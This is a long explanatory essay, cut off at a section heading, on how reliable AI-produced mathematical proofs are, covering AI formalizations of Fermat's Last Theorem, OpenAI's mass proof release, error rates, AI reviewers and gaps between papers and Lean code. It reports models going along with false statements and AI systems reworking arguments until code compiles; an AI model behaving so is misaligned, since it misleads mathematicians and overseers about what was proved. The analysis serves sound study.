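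He was less impressed by what it adds to mathematics. In the passage that commenters quote, he writes that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and he says most number theorists were 100% sure.

It also does not finish his own project. Besides a formal proof, he had promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to create such a document, and Claude formalized the older proof.

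Claude's assessment, which Anthropic published with the timeline, supports him. Claude described the proof as unreadable as mathematics and too specialized for Mathlib. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. When Anthropic updated the project to a newer version of Lean, about a fifth of the main proof files needed individual repairs. A mathematician who wants to know why Fermat's Last Theorem is true will learn more from the 1995 account than from the 13 million lines of Lean.

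### How many flaws reached the theorem?

| Theorem | Reason for formalizing it | Work involved | Flaws in the accepted proof | Effect on the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Referees could not check everything | About 20 work-years | One serious gap and many small errors | None |
| Four-color theorem | Unease about a computer proof | About 60,000 lines | No serious flaw reported | None |
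| Scholze's liquid theorem | The author's own doubts | A team for about 18 months | Slight imprecisions | None |
| Shchur's Morse lemma | Part of a geometry library | Part of a larger library | A gap in the main proof | None |
| Roby's theorem | Groundwork for crystalline cohomology | About 10,500 lines so far | A false step in a lemma | None |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A test of AI | 11 days of AI work | None reported | None |

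Three of the six proofs had a gap that needed a new argument, but all three theorems still held. The small errors in the Kepler proof were also local. The two faulty steps that are easiest to describe looked routine. Hales and Ferguson slid an island across a sphere without checking whether anything was in its way, and Roby quoted a theorem that he had proved himself.

Six theorems are too few to show that accepted theorems are nearly always true. Even if a third of all accepted theorems were false, six chosen at random would all be true about 9% of the time. These six were also not a random sample. Buzzard points out that people who formalize mathematics have tended to pick theorems that look impressive and that their tools can handle. They also prefer theorems they believe, since few people would spend years on a formal proof of something that might be false. Google DeepMind's audit covers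 thousands of less famous papers, but mathematicians have not yet separated its real findings from its misreadings.

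## What kinds of mistakes do AI systems make in informal proofs?

Claude's agents approved some false statements while they worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's kernel would have kept any supposed proof of one out of the finished result. When an AI system writes a proof in ordinary prose, no kernel checks it, so mistakes stay in the text until a person or another program finds them.

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, is a large collection of informal proofs. Its 722 papers address 372 open problems, and more than half of the papers came without Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average computing effort of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Almost all the results came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

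### How one sign error reached three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

A wrong sign is harmless if the argument uses only a number's absolute value, which is the same for −5 and 5. But if the argument needs two terms to cancel, a wrong sign turns x − x, which is 0, into x + x, and every step that relies on the cancellation fails. The withdrawals show that the arguments failed, but the theorems may still be true.

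The error was found in less than 24 hours, while Kempe's took 11 years. This is encouraging, but the release attracted an unusual amount of attention, and errors in its more obscure papers could go unnoticed for much longer.

Other papers in the release also depend on each other. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the example of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. A 62-page paper in the release deals with solutions in fractions, and it relies on two other papers from the release that nobody had confirmed by October 10. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance (0.95³) of holding.

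Human mathematics has such chains too, as the quasithin case showed. But they usually grow over years, which gives people time to test one result before they build on it.

The way OpenAI obtained the papers also affects how many errors to expect. Even a model that rarely accepts flawed proofs can produce an unreliable collection if it attempts enough hard problems. Leech and colleagues report that the model tried about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372. If it accepted a flawed proof for just 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, about 36 of the claimed results would be false, or about a tenth.

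### What reviewers have confirmed

By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 of the 722 papers, or about 2.4%. Like a count of printed corrections, this figure includes only errors that someone had found and reported, in this case within four days. In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman objected that people were treating the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had a chance to check the solutions.

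The evidence is strongest for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. The real parts of these zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A 199-page paper in the release proves that no zero has real part above 7/8. The proof has a Lean version, which someone outside OpenAI checked again.

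In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The weaker theorem is therefore true even if OpenAI's paper has a gap. Alpöge released no prose version of his proof because, as Quanta Magazine reports, Claude's attempts at one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

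Most of the other papers have no such support. Chen, Xiao and Zhang, for example, still treated OpenAI's preprint on limit cycles as unverified.

Reviewers have had longer to examine ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. But some results have more support than others. Other researchers have reused the method of one proof. They have also confirmed that Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them, is false. Nobody has independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of counterexamples to that conjecture.

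These ten results are also a favorable sample. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a Lean version of each argument.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that *OSVerify*, a checking system that runs on frontier AI models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

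The difference between 2.4% and eleven out of eleven resembles the difference between printed corrections and Bergman's reviews, since reviewers who look harder find more problems. The eleven preprints also resemble the Kepler proof, whose theorem held up although its written argument needed work.

### From olympiad problems to research problems

To measure how often AI proofs are wrong, researchers need people to grade them, because a model can often guess the correct final answer without being able to justify it. In *Proof or Bluff*, a discussion on the Lean forum, van Doorn and Buzzard (2025) considered one of the first such tests. Researchers had given the latest public models the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and graded the written proofs. The models averaged less than 2 points out of 42.

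People in the same discussion had been trying a standard university exercise, which is to prove that every sequentially compact metric space is compact. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two points. It is sequentially compact if every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. It is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers the space, finitely many of them cover it.

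Claude 3.7 asserted that each point of a metric space lies in only finitely many open sets. This is false even on the number line, where 0 lies in the open interval (−1/n, 1/n) for every positive integer n. Gemini 2.5's mistake was subtler. It used the theorem that a metric space is compact exactly when it is complete and totally bounded, but when asked to prove that theorem, it relied on the statement it was supposed to be proving.

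These failures are now out of date. Within two days, a participant reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25% on the olympiad, and within three weeks another reported that o4-mini had solved the compactness exercise. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in prose.

Researchers then needed harder problems. First Proof began in early 2026, when a group of mathematicians including Mohammed Abouzaid and Martin Hairer contributed ten problems from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until the deadline. Scientific American reported that almost as soon as the answers were released, experts began questioning solutions that had at first looked credible.

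*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at all ten problems, which an internal model made with limited human supervision. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the proofs were likely correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It had been confident about another that turned out to be wrong, and specialists were still examining several more.

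In a second round, four AI systems submitted proofs, and two or three mathematicians refereed them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports to test automatic proof checkers. It leaves out one system because each of its proofs had so many errors. Of the remaining 16 proofs, 3 are correct and 13 contain a total of 24 recorded errors.

Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, which shows that a finished-looking proof from a 2026 model could easily be wrong if the problem was near the limit of the model's ability. This is not a fair estimate of how well AI does in general, because the organizers had chosen problems that no frontier model could solve when the problems were released, and the sample was meant for testing checkers. The sample also predates the models behind OpenAI's autumn results.

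### Asking for a proof of something false

Somebody working on an open problem does not know whether the statement is true, so it matters what a model does when asked to prove a false one. For example, a model asked to prove that √4 is irrational should point out that √4 is 2. A bad response would adapt the proof for √2, which requires the false step that a number is a multiple of 4 whenever its square is, and hide that step in fluent prose.

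In 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev tested whether models would go along with false statements. For their benchmark, BrokenMath, they altered competition problems so that the statements to prove became false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. That model is more than a year old, and there is little evidence about the newest models. Encouragingly, 78 of the 372 results in the October release are counterexamples, so the model behind it could evidently conclude that a general statement was false, but we can't tell from this how often it "proved" false ones.

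### Sorting the errors

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) divides errors into fatal ones, which prevent the proof from reaching its conclusion, and recoverable ones, which someone can fix without changing the main strategy. Treating a necessary condition as sufficient is fatal. For example, every multiple of 4 is even, but proving that a number is even does not show that it is a multiple of 4. Omitting a small justification is recoverable. Graders do not have to record errors after the first fatal one, so the benchmark does not provide a full count of the errors in a proof.

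A fatal error in this sense ruins the argument, but the theorem may still be true. Sorting AI mistakes by the four situations described at the beginning helps show what happens to the theorem.

| Flaw | Example | Position of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| An omitted step | A Gemini 2.5 proof of the compactness exercise cites the Lebesgue number lemma, which itself takes some work to prove | True; a textbook fills the gap |
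| A false lemma under a true theorem | Claude 3.7 claims that each point lies in finitely many open sets | True; the proof needs a different argument |
| A false theorem | GPT-5 goes along with altered statements in BrokenMath | False; no repair is possible |
| A cited result that nobody has properly checked | The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two new papers | Depends on those papers |

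*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems about counting and arrangements, includes two kinds of failure that do not fit this table. In one, the proof may be valid but is for a different statement. In the other, the solution makes correct observations without finding the central idea. A reader could approve every line of such a solution and still have no proof of the theorem.

*ComBench* also has a category for faulty induction, in which the author removes one object and applies the result to the rest, even though the rest no longer satisfies the assumptions. Suppose roads connect three towns in a row, A–B–C. Someone proving a result about connected networks by induction might remove a town and apply the result to the smaller network. If the town is B, A and C are no longer connected, so the result does not apply. Human authors make similar mistakes, as Roos did.

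These categories describe what can go wrong, but not which errors are most common in research papers. To find that out, someone would have to classify the errors in a large random sample of recent AI papers, including errors nobody has noticed yet.

### How well does AI find errors in proofs?

People cannot referee hundreds of long papers quickly, so AI systems increasingly review each other's proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives an example of how this can go wrong. At the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, Joel Kamnitzer presented a conjecture that two bases, constructed in very different ways, coincide. Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of it.

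1. GPT-6 Pro wrote the proof, and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. *OSVerify* then found a major error.
2. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but *OSVerify* found another error that broke the proof.

The author and all three reviewers were OpenAI systems, so they may well have had similar blind spots. If each review had an independent 50% chance of missing a fatal error, all three would miss it one time in eight. Similar blind spots would make that more likely, and if the reviewers all overlooked the same things, the second and third reviews would add nothing.

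The same paper describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft. Under the same assumption of independence, a fatal error would pass all twelve rounds once in 4,096 times. Using models from two companies makes independence more plausible, but Tang's experience is a reason not to take that number literally.

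Reviewers can also report errors that are not there. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs by Claude Opus with those in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid. Two experts checked every error that an AI judge reported in the model's proofs, confirming 26 and rejecting three. In the rejected cases, the judge faulted the model for leaving out cubes, which Heath's proof covered, although the statements were only about squares.

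Sienicki and Sienicki describe a false alarm caused by PDF text extraction. One of the assessments reported a polarity error, in which something appears as its opposite. The typeset source showed a bar over the symbol, but the extraction had dropped it. Checkers that read extracted text could repeat this mistake across many papers.

A useful test therefore has to measure more than whether a checker rejects wrong proofs. The test based on First Proof gives credit for rejecting a wrong proof only if the checker also identifies the correct reason. Without this requirement, a checker that rejected every proof would be right about 13 of the 16.

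### Repairs by AI

AI systems can often fix a mistake once someone has pointed it out. In the comparison with Euclid, the model received the statement, the earlier results it could cite and a summary of the error to avoid, but not the human proof. It then proved each of the 26 cases again. Euclid's propositions are elementary and their proofs are widely available online, so this is much easier than repairing research proofs.

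Repairs to research proofs have had mixed results. The eleven preprints kept their main conclusions after revision, but the repaired version of Tang's proof failed for a new reason, as Wiles's first repairs had. An AI system can try repairs much faster than a person can, but speed helps only if there is a reliable way to detect when the proof is still broken.

AI can also help resolve suspected gaps in human proofs. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to formalize part of the proof of a major theorem about quantum computing and verification. When an agent or reviewer thought that the Lean version and the paper disagreed, the project's rules required a note that isolated the step and gave either a counterexample or a precise claim that others could try to refute. The rules did not allow weakening the Lean statement to make the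 code work.

The project produced 25 of these notes. Some led to a corrected statement and others to a repair of the formal proof. In some cases the step in the paper was fine, so not every note corresponds to an error in the human proof. The procedure is still valuable because it makes an agent say exactly what it thinks is wrong, as Katz's questions did for Wiles.

### How do AI errors compare with human errors?

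Human mathematicians state their theorems less carefully than one might expect. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics. Seven of them left out an assumption without which the theorem is false. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, like forgetting to exclude the empty set when stating that "every finite set of numbers has a largest element". Experts usually supply such conditions without thinking.

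FrontierMath, a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, had more errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review in which the research group Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Neither figure is an error rate for published proofs, but together with Bergman's one paper in three, they make it hard to argue that AI mathematics is unreliable just because people keep finding mistakes in it.

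AI systems also make the same kinds of error as people, such as sign errors, false lemmas and misapplied theorems. The clearest difference is that one model's errors may be related across papers. Hundreds of human papers have hundreds of authors with different training and weaknesses, but OpenAI's model wrote all 722 of its papers. If it tends to overlook a certain special case, it may do so in every paper where the case comes up, much as the Italian geometers shared intuitions about which cases they could ignore.

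Fluent writing may also be weaker evidence that a proof is correct when it comes from AI. Human authors often write vaguely about steps they don't understand, and experienced referees learn to check those passages for errors. A language model can write about a false step as smoothly as about a true one. The First Proof solutions that looked credible until experts examined them are consistent with this, but nobody seems to have measured whether referees miss more errors in proofs written by AI than in those written by people.

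There is even less evidence about citations. Language models are known for inventing references, and an invented theorem could hide a gap from a reader who does not look it up. Good counts of invented references in recent mathematical papers are hard to find. Public complaints have also concerned other problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports mathematicians' objections to OpenAI's approach in August. In October, OpenAI promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases.

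A mathematician's track record is some evidence of whether their next paper is correct, which is one reason referees can check selectively. In the 2025 forum discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that an AI system could earn a similar reputation only after people had checked many of its proofs, and that the reputation might not carry over to the next version.

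## Does a checked formal proof show that the paper is right?

A formal proof could make an AI system's track record less important, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. But someone who says that a paper "is checked in Lean" may mean any of three things:

- the kernel has accepted a proof of some formal statement;
- the formal statement says the same thing as the paper's theorem, a match called statement fidelity;
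- the proof printed in the paper is correct.

The kernel checks only that the formal statement has a proof. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, points out that this proof holds only relative to the axioms and assumptions in the code. If the code assumes a large theorem as an axiom, as Google DeepMind's audit does with its megatheorems, the kernel has checked only that the rest follows from it.

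Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He writes on his blog Xena that he refused to make any claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile, meaning that Lean had processed it without errors. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

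### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's Xena post includes a short formal statement that is easy to misread. With the letters changed, it is:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false. Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers, so a correct version has to include that condition:

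`∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

Both lines compile as statements, because at that stage Lean checks only that the symbols fit together. But no proof of the first line will compile unless the kernel has a soundness bug, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually notice the mistake.

Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If "n ≥ 3" in the corrected version became "n = 4", the statement would still be true, since Fermat proved that case. The kernel would accept a correct proof of it, and a reader who looked only at the theorem's name could believe that the code proved every case. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports that a formal statement can compile even if it omits a hypothesis, changes the kind of object involved or is vacuous. For example, a theorem about all numbers n that are both at least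 3 and less than 3 is vacuous, because no such numbers exist and any claim about them is therefore true.

### When the statement takes thousands of lines

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof can reduce human checking to deciding whether the formal statement is the theorem people meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this check takes about a minute. Anthropic's proof has 13 million lines, but its main statement is one line about whole numbers, addition and powers.

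Other theorems are much harder to state. The Hodge conjecture is an open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, and Mathlib does not yet define some of the objects it involves. Xena describes a formal statement of the conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib and was submitted to a collection of conjectures that Google DeepMind maintains.

The same difficulty arises with the classification of finite simple groups, for which the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines in over 900 files of Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that a reader would need to check. These include definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the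 definitions carefully.

*The Industrialization of Noise* names specification, the problem of stating formally what one wants to prove, as one of three fatal flaws in automated proof. That is too sweeping, since Fermat's Last Theorem is trivial to state formally. But specification is a real problem for the classification, because few people could read those 5,600 lines and recognize a wrong definition.

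### How a proof tests the definitions

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable because a mistake in the statement can make it impossible to prove. For example, if someone typed 8 instead of 7 in "every prime below 12 is one of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11", the statement would be false and no one could prove it. Similarly, if the definition of one exceptional group described some other group by mistake, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The classification would then be false as stated, and the kernel would not accept a proof.

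This evidence covers only mistakes that make the statement false. If someone added 9 to the list of primes, the proof that every prime below 12 is on the list would still go through. An overly broad definition could likewise add extra groups to the classification without anyone noticing. If every group satisfied the definition of one of the families, the theorem would be trivial. A separate formal proof that every group on the list is finite and simple would rule out many mistakes of this kind.

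So a successful proof is better evidence for some definitions than for others. It is good evidence that Axiom's list leaves nothing out, including in the quasithin case, whose proof was missing for two decades, but weaker evidence that everything on the list belongs there.

### Code that leaves out the main theorem

About 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release come with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture itself, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement.

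A document on the homotopy hypothesis, the idea that ∞-groupoids describe all spaces up to deformation, may be a second example. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the document's Lean code also leaves out the main theorem. (Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem was a strict version of the homotopy hypothesis.)

OpenAI never said that the code proved every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published its results before some of the formal versions were complete. These 38 cases are therefore not mistakes in the proofs, but anyone who assumes that Lean code always includes a formal proof of the main theorem will overcount by about 15%. Nobody has yet checked the other statements systematically, though Buzzard knows of no reason to expect them to fail.

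### How faithfully do AI systems translate?

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses Meta's announcement in the spring of 2026 that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Users of the Lean forum soon found problems. Meta reported that the AI had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the AI had proved the results that were already in Mathlib and failed on all the others.

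*Paper2Lean* (2026) reports much better results for an AI system that formalizes whole research papers. Experts compared 494 formalized items with the 20 optimization papers they came from and judged 473 (96%) faithful. That still leaves about one unfaithful item per paper. If an unfaithful item is a definition, every theorem that uses it may mean something different from what the author intended.

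An author who knows what a theorem was supposed to say is a good person to check its formal statement. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper, and marks any hypothesis the paper leaves implicit. The author can check this list without reading the Lean proofs. In a test on a paper about optimal transport, the system proved all 12 results as printed. In a test on a paper about neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of which was a main result.

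This works less well for a paper written by AI, because no human author can say what each lemma was meant to be. A reader can still compare the main theorem with a well-known conjecture such as Lech's, which mathematicians stated long before the AI tried to prove it. But the reader has no earlier statement to compare with the definitions and lemmas that the AI introduces itself.

### A correct formal proof from a wrong argument

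Even if the formal statement is faithful and the kernel has accepted a proof, the proof in the paper may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In one, an AI starts with a correct formal statement and a prose proof, and it succeeds if it finds any Lean proof of the statement. In the other, it has to translate every definition, theorem and proof in a text without changing the meaning.

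They demonstrate the difference with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. But at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. They gave the argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as their proof and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), whose factors are both nonnegative when x is at least −1. The theorem therefore has a formal proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

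A correct argument can also change when it is translated into Lean. Another of their examples proves that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² never add up to a negative number. Their prose proof first changes to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips this step and instead uses the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For a 2×2 matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b in the other two places, this is a² + 2b² + d². Both proofs are valid, but the Lean proof does not check the change of coordinates.

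Such changes are likely when the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. An AI revises its code until it compiles, and if a step in the written proof is false, it can succeed only by finding a different step. Without notes like those the MIP* = RE project required, readers cannot tell whether the AI followed the paper or repaired it.

Bergman's reviews give a rough idea of how often a paper with a true result has a faulty proof. If attempts at formal proof had exposed all 11 papers with a false result, 17 of the other 73 (23%) would still have contained a faulty proof. A formal proof of the theorem makes the paper more likely to be right because it rules out a false theorem, but it doesn't rule out errors in the paper's own proof, which are more common. This is why Hales and his colleagues would not vouch for the original proof of the Kepler conjecture.

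### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that the smooth solution breaks down after a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can blow up when a suitable smooth external force acts on the fluid. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that the paper containing the proof has 166 pages and that OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean. It roughly estimates that the same work would take 132,800 hours by hand.

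The formal code proves two versions of the result, described in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository. Both hold for every positive viscosity, the fluid's resistance to flowing. The first is that, in unbounded space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever with bounded kinetic energy. The second is a similar result for flows that repeat in space. These are two of the four alternatives in the official description of the prize problem.

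Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the code with the paper and found that they do not match. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a square with opposite sides joined. The paper starts with a smooth function F whose average is zero and looks for a function φ whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. It then bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5.

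The number comes from splitting F into waves. Each wave has a frequency k = (k₁, k₂), and |k| is its size.

1. To get from F to φ, one divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be close to 0, but never much smaller than 1/|k|, so the division makes the wave larger by at most about a factor of |k|.
2. Taking m derivatives of φ adds another m factors of |k|.
3. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F removes m + 4 factors. What remains is at most a constant times 1/|k|³.
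4. The number of frequencies of size about n is proportional to n. Adding up all the waves therefore gives at most a constant times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ···, which is finite.

The Lean proof assumes a bound on one more derivative and gets 1/|k|⁴. This also makes the sum finite, but the estimate is weaker because it requires more information about F. The difference doesn't suggest that the paper's estimate is wrong, since 1/|k|³ is already small enough to make the sum finite. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so the fifth extra derivative exists, and the formal proof reaches the final theorem without the sharper estimate.

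The other difference is larger. To show that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends only on the difference between their velocities, but the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier special case and another inequality, which adds the extra term. Bastounis and colleagues describe the two bounds as hard to compare.

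### Does the mismatch matter?

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and Hales lists blow-up with forcing among theorems with formal proofs. The dispute is about whether the Lean proof also confirms the paper's argument.

The headline of Reed's (2026) article for the news site El-Balad refers to a "proof error", which goes further than Hansen does. The article quotes him as saying "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", and adds that they do not say it is correct either. His co-author Fabian Circelli objects to what he sees as an attempt to replace peer review with formalization.

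OpenAI does not seem to have published a direct reply. It describes the code in its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers on Navier–Stokes and a related set of equations. This description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but misleading if readers take it to include every lemma as printed.

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports the view of Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the organization that develops Lean, on mismatches in general. De Moura considers mistakes in stating a problem serious, but is less worried about differences in the argument if the solution still holds. This is convincing for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But the Lean code supports the version of Lemma 8.6 with m + 5 derivatives, so a mathematician who needs m + 4 for another paper has to check the prose.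 So does someone who hopes to learn from the paper why the fluid blows up.

### Is a perfectly faithful translator possible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. A textbook might give a polynomial p(n, x₁, x₂, …) and define s as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, x₂, …. It might then set r = 1/(s + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if s exists.

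Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, there is a solution with x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so s does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A formal version can therefore take s to be 0 and r to be 1, and Lean will accept that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. A faithful translator would have to notice that s does not exist and refuse to translate the statement.

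No program can do so in every case. For any computer program, there is a polynomial p such that p = 0 has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Then s exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding whether a program does this is harder than Turing's halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on one given input. No program can solve even the halting problem. More complicated definitions of s make the task harder still, without limit. In this sense, the paper calls faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

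The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary papers. It applies to a translator that must handle every possible text and may never answer "I don't know". A person following a fixed method would face the same limit. Most authors prove that a number exists before they use it, and a translator in doubt could leave the number's existence as an explicit gap. A Lean proof can also compile without following the paper, which is a simpler explanation for the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof.

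### HumanLean

Cole reported in December 2026 that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich had found inconsistencies between papers and code in work from OpenAI and Axiom and among 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases the paper described one method and the code used another. The group's system, HumanLean, is meant to produce Lean code that is easier to compare with a paper and that states its assumptions and cited results explicitly.

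The group tested its approach by formalizing nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is promising, but nine papers is a small sample. If the code missed the main theorem as often as in OpenAI's release, nine randomly chosen papers would still all pass that part of the check about 28% of the time. The reviewers also looked for other mismatches, so the test was stricter than this comparison suggests.

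De Moura questions whether another AI tool is the right solution. His doubt is reasonable because Meta's project also used AI systems to check fidelity, and they missed errors that people found quickly. In the nine-paper test, people made the final comparison, but Vechev says there are too few experts to do this for many papers.

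## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Bastounis and colleagues accepted the result of Lean's check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, but Lean is software and can have faults. In July 2026, an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, and Lean accepted it. According to the conjecture, repeating a simple procedure from any positive whole number always leads to 1: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1.

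### What a reader has to trust

The kernel makes the final check of every Lean proof, but a reader still has to trust the following:

- The axioms and rules of Lean's logic must not contradict each other.
- The kernel must apply those rules correctly.
- The compiler must turn the kernel's source code into a working program, and the runtime (the code that handles memory and large numbers while a program runs) must work too.
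- The computer must carry out the program's instructions correctly.

The logic is probably the safest of these. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some very large sets added. A contradiction in that logic would therefore lead to a contradiction in that set theory.

Bugs in compilers and runtimes are more likely. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of a test that ran a program with a Lean proof of correctness 105 million times. The program's own code had no memory errors, but the test exposed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including one in Lean's runtime.

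The axiom report helps with the first item. For an ordinary theorem, it lists at most the three standard axioms: propositional extensionality, choice and quotient soundness. It includes axioms that a proof uses only through a lemma it cites, so an author cannot hide an assumption deep in the code. But a kernel fault adds no axiom, so a false theorem whose proof exploits such a fault can have a normal report. The program that produces the report may also have bugs, so Rute (2025) argued on the Lean forum that a serious checking tool should work out the axioms itself.

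### The kernel fault behind the Collatz "disproof"

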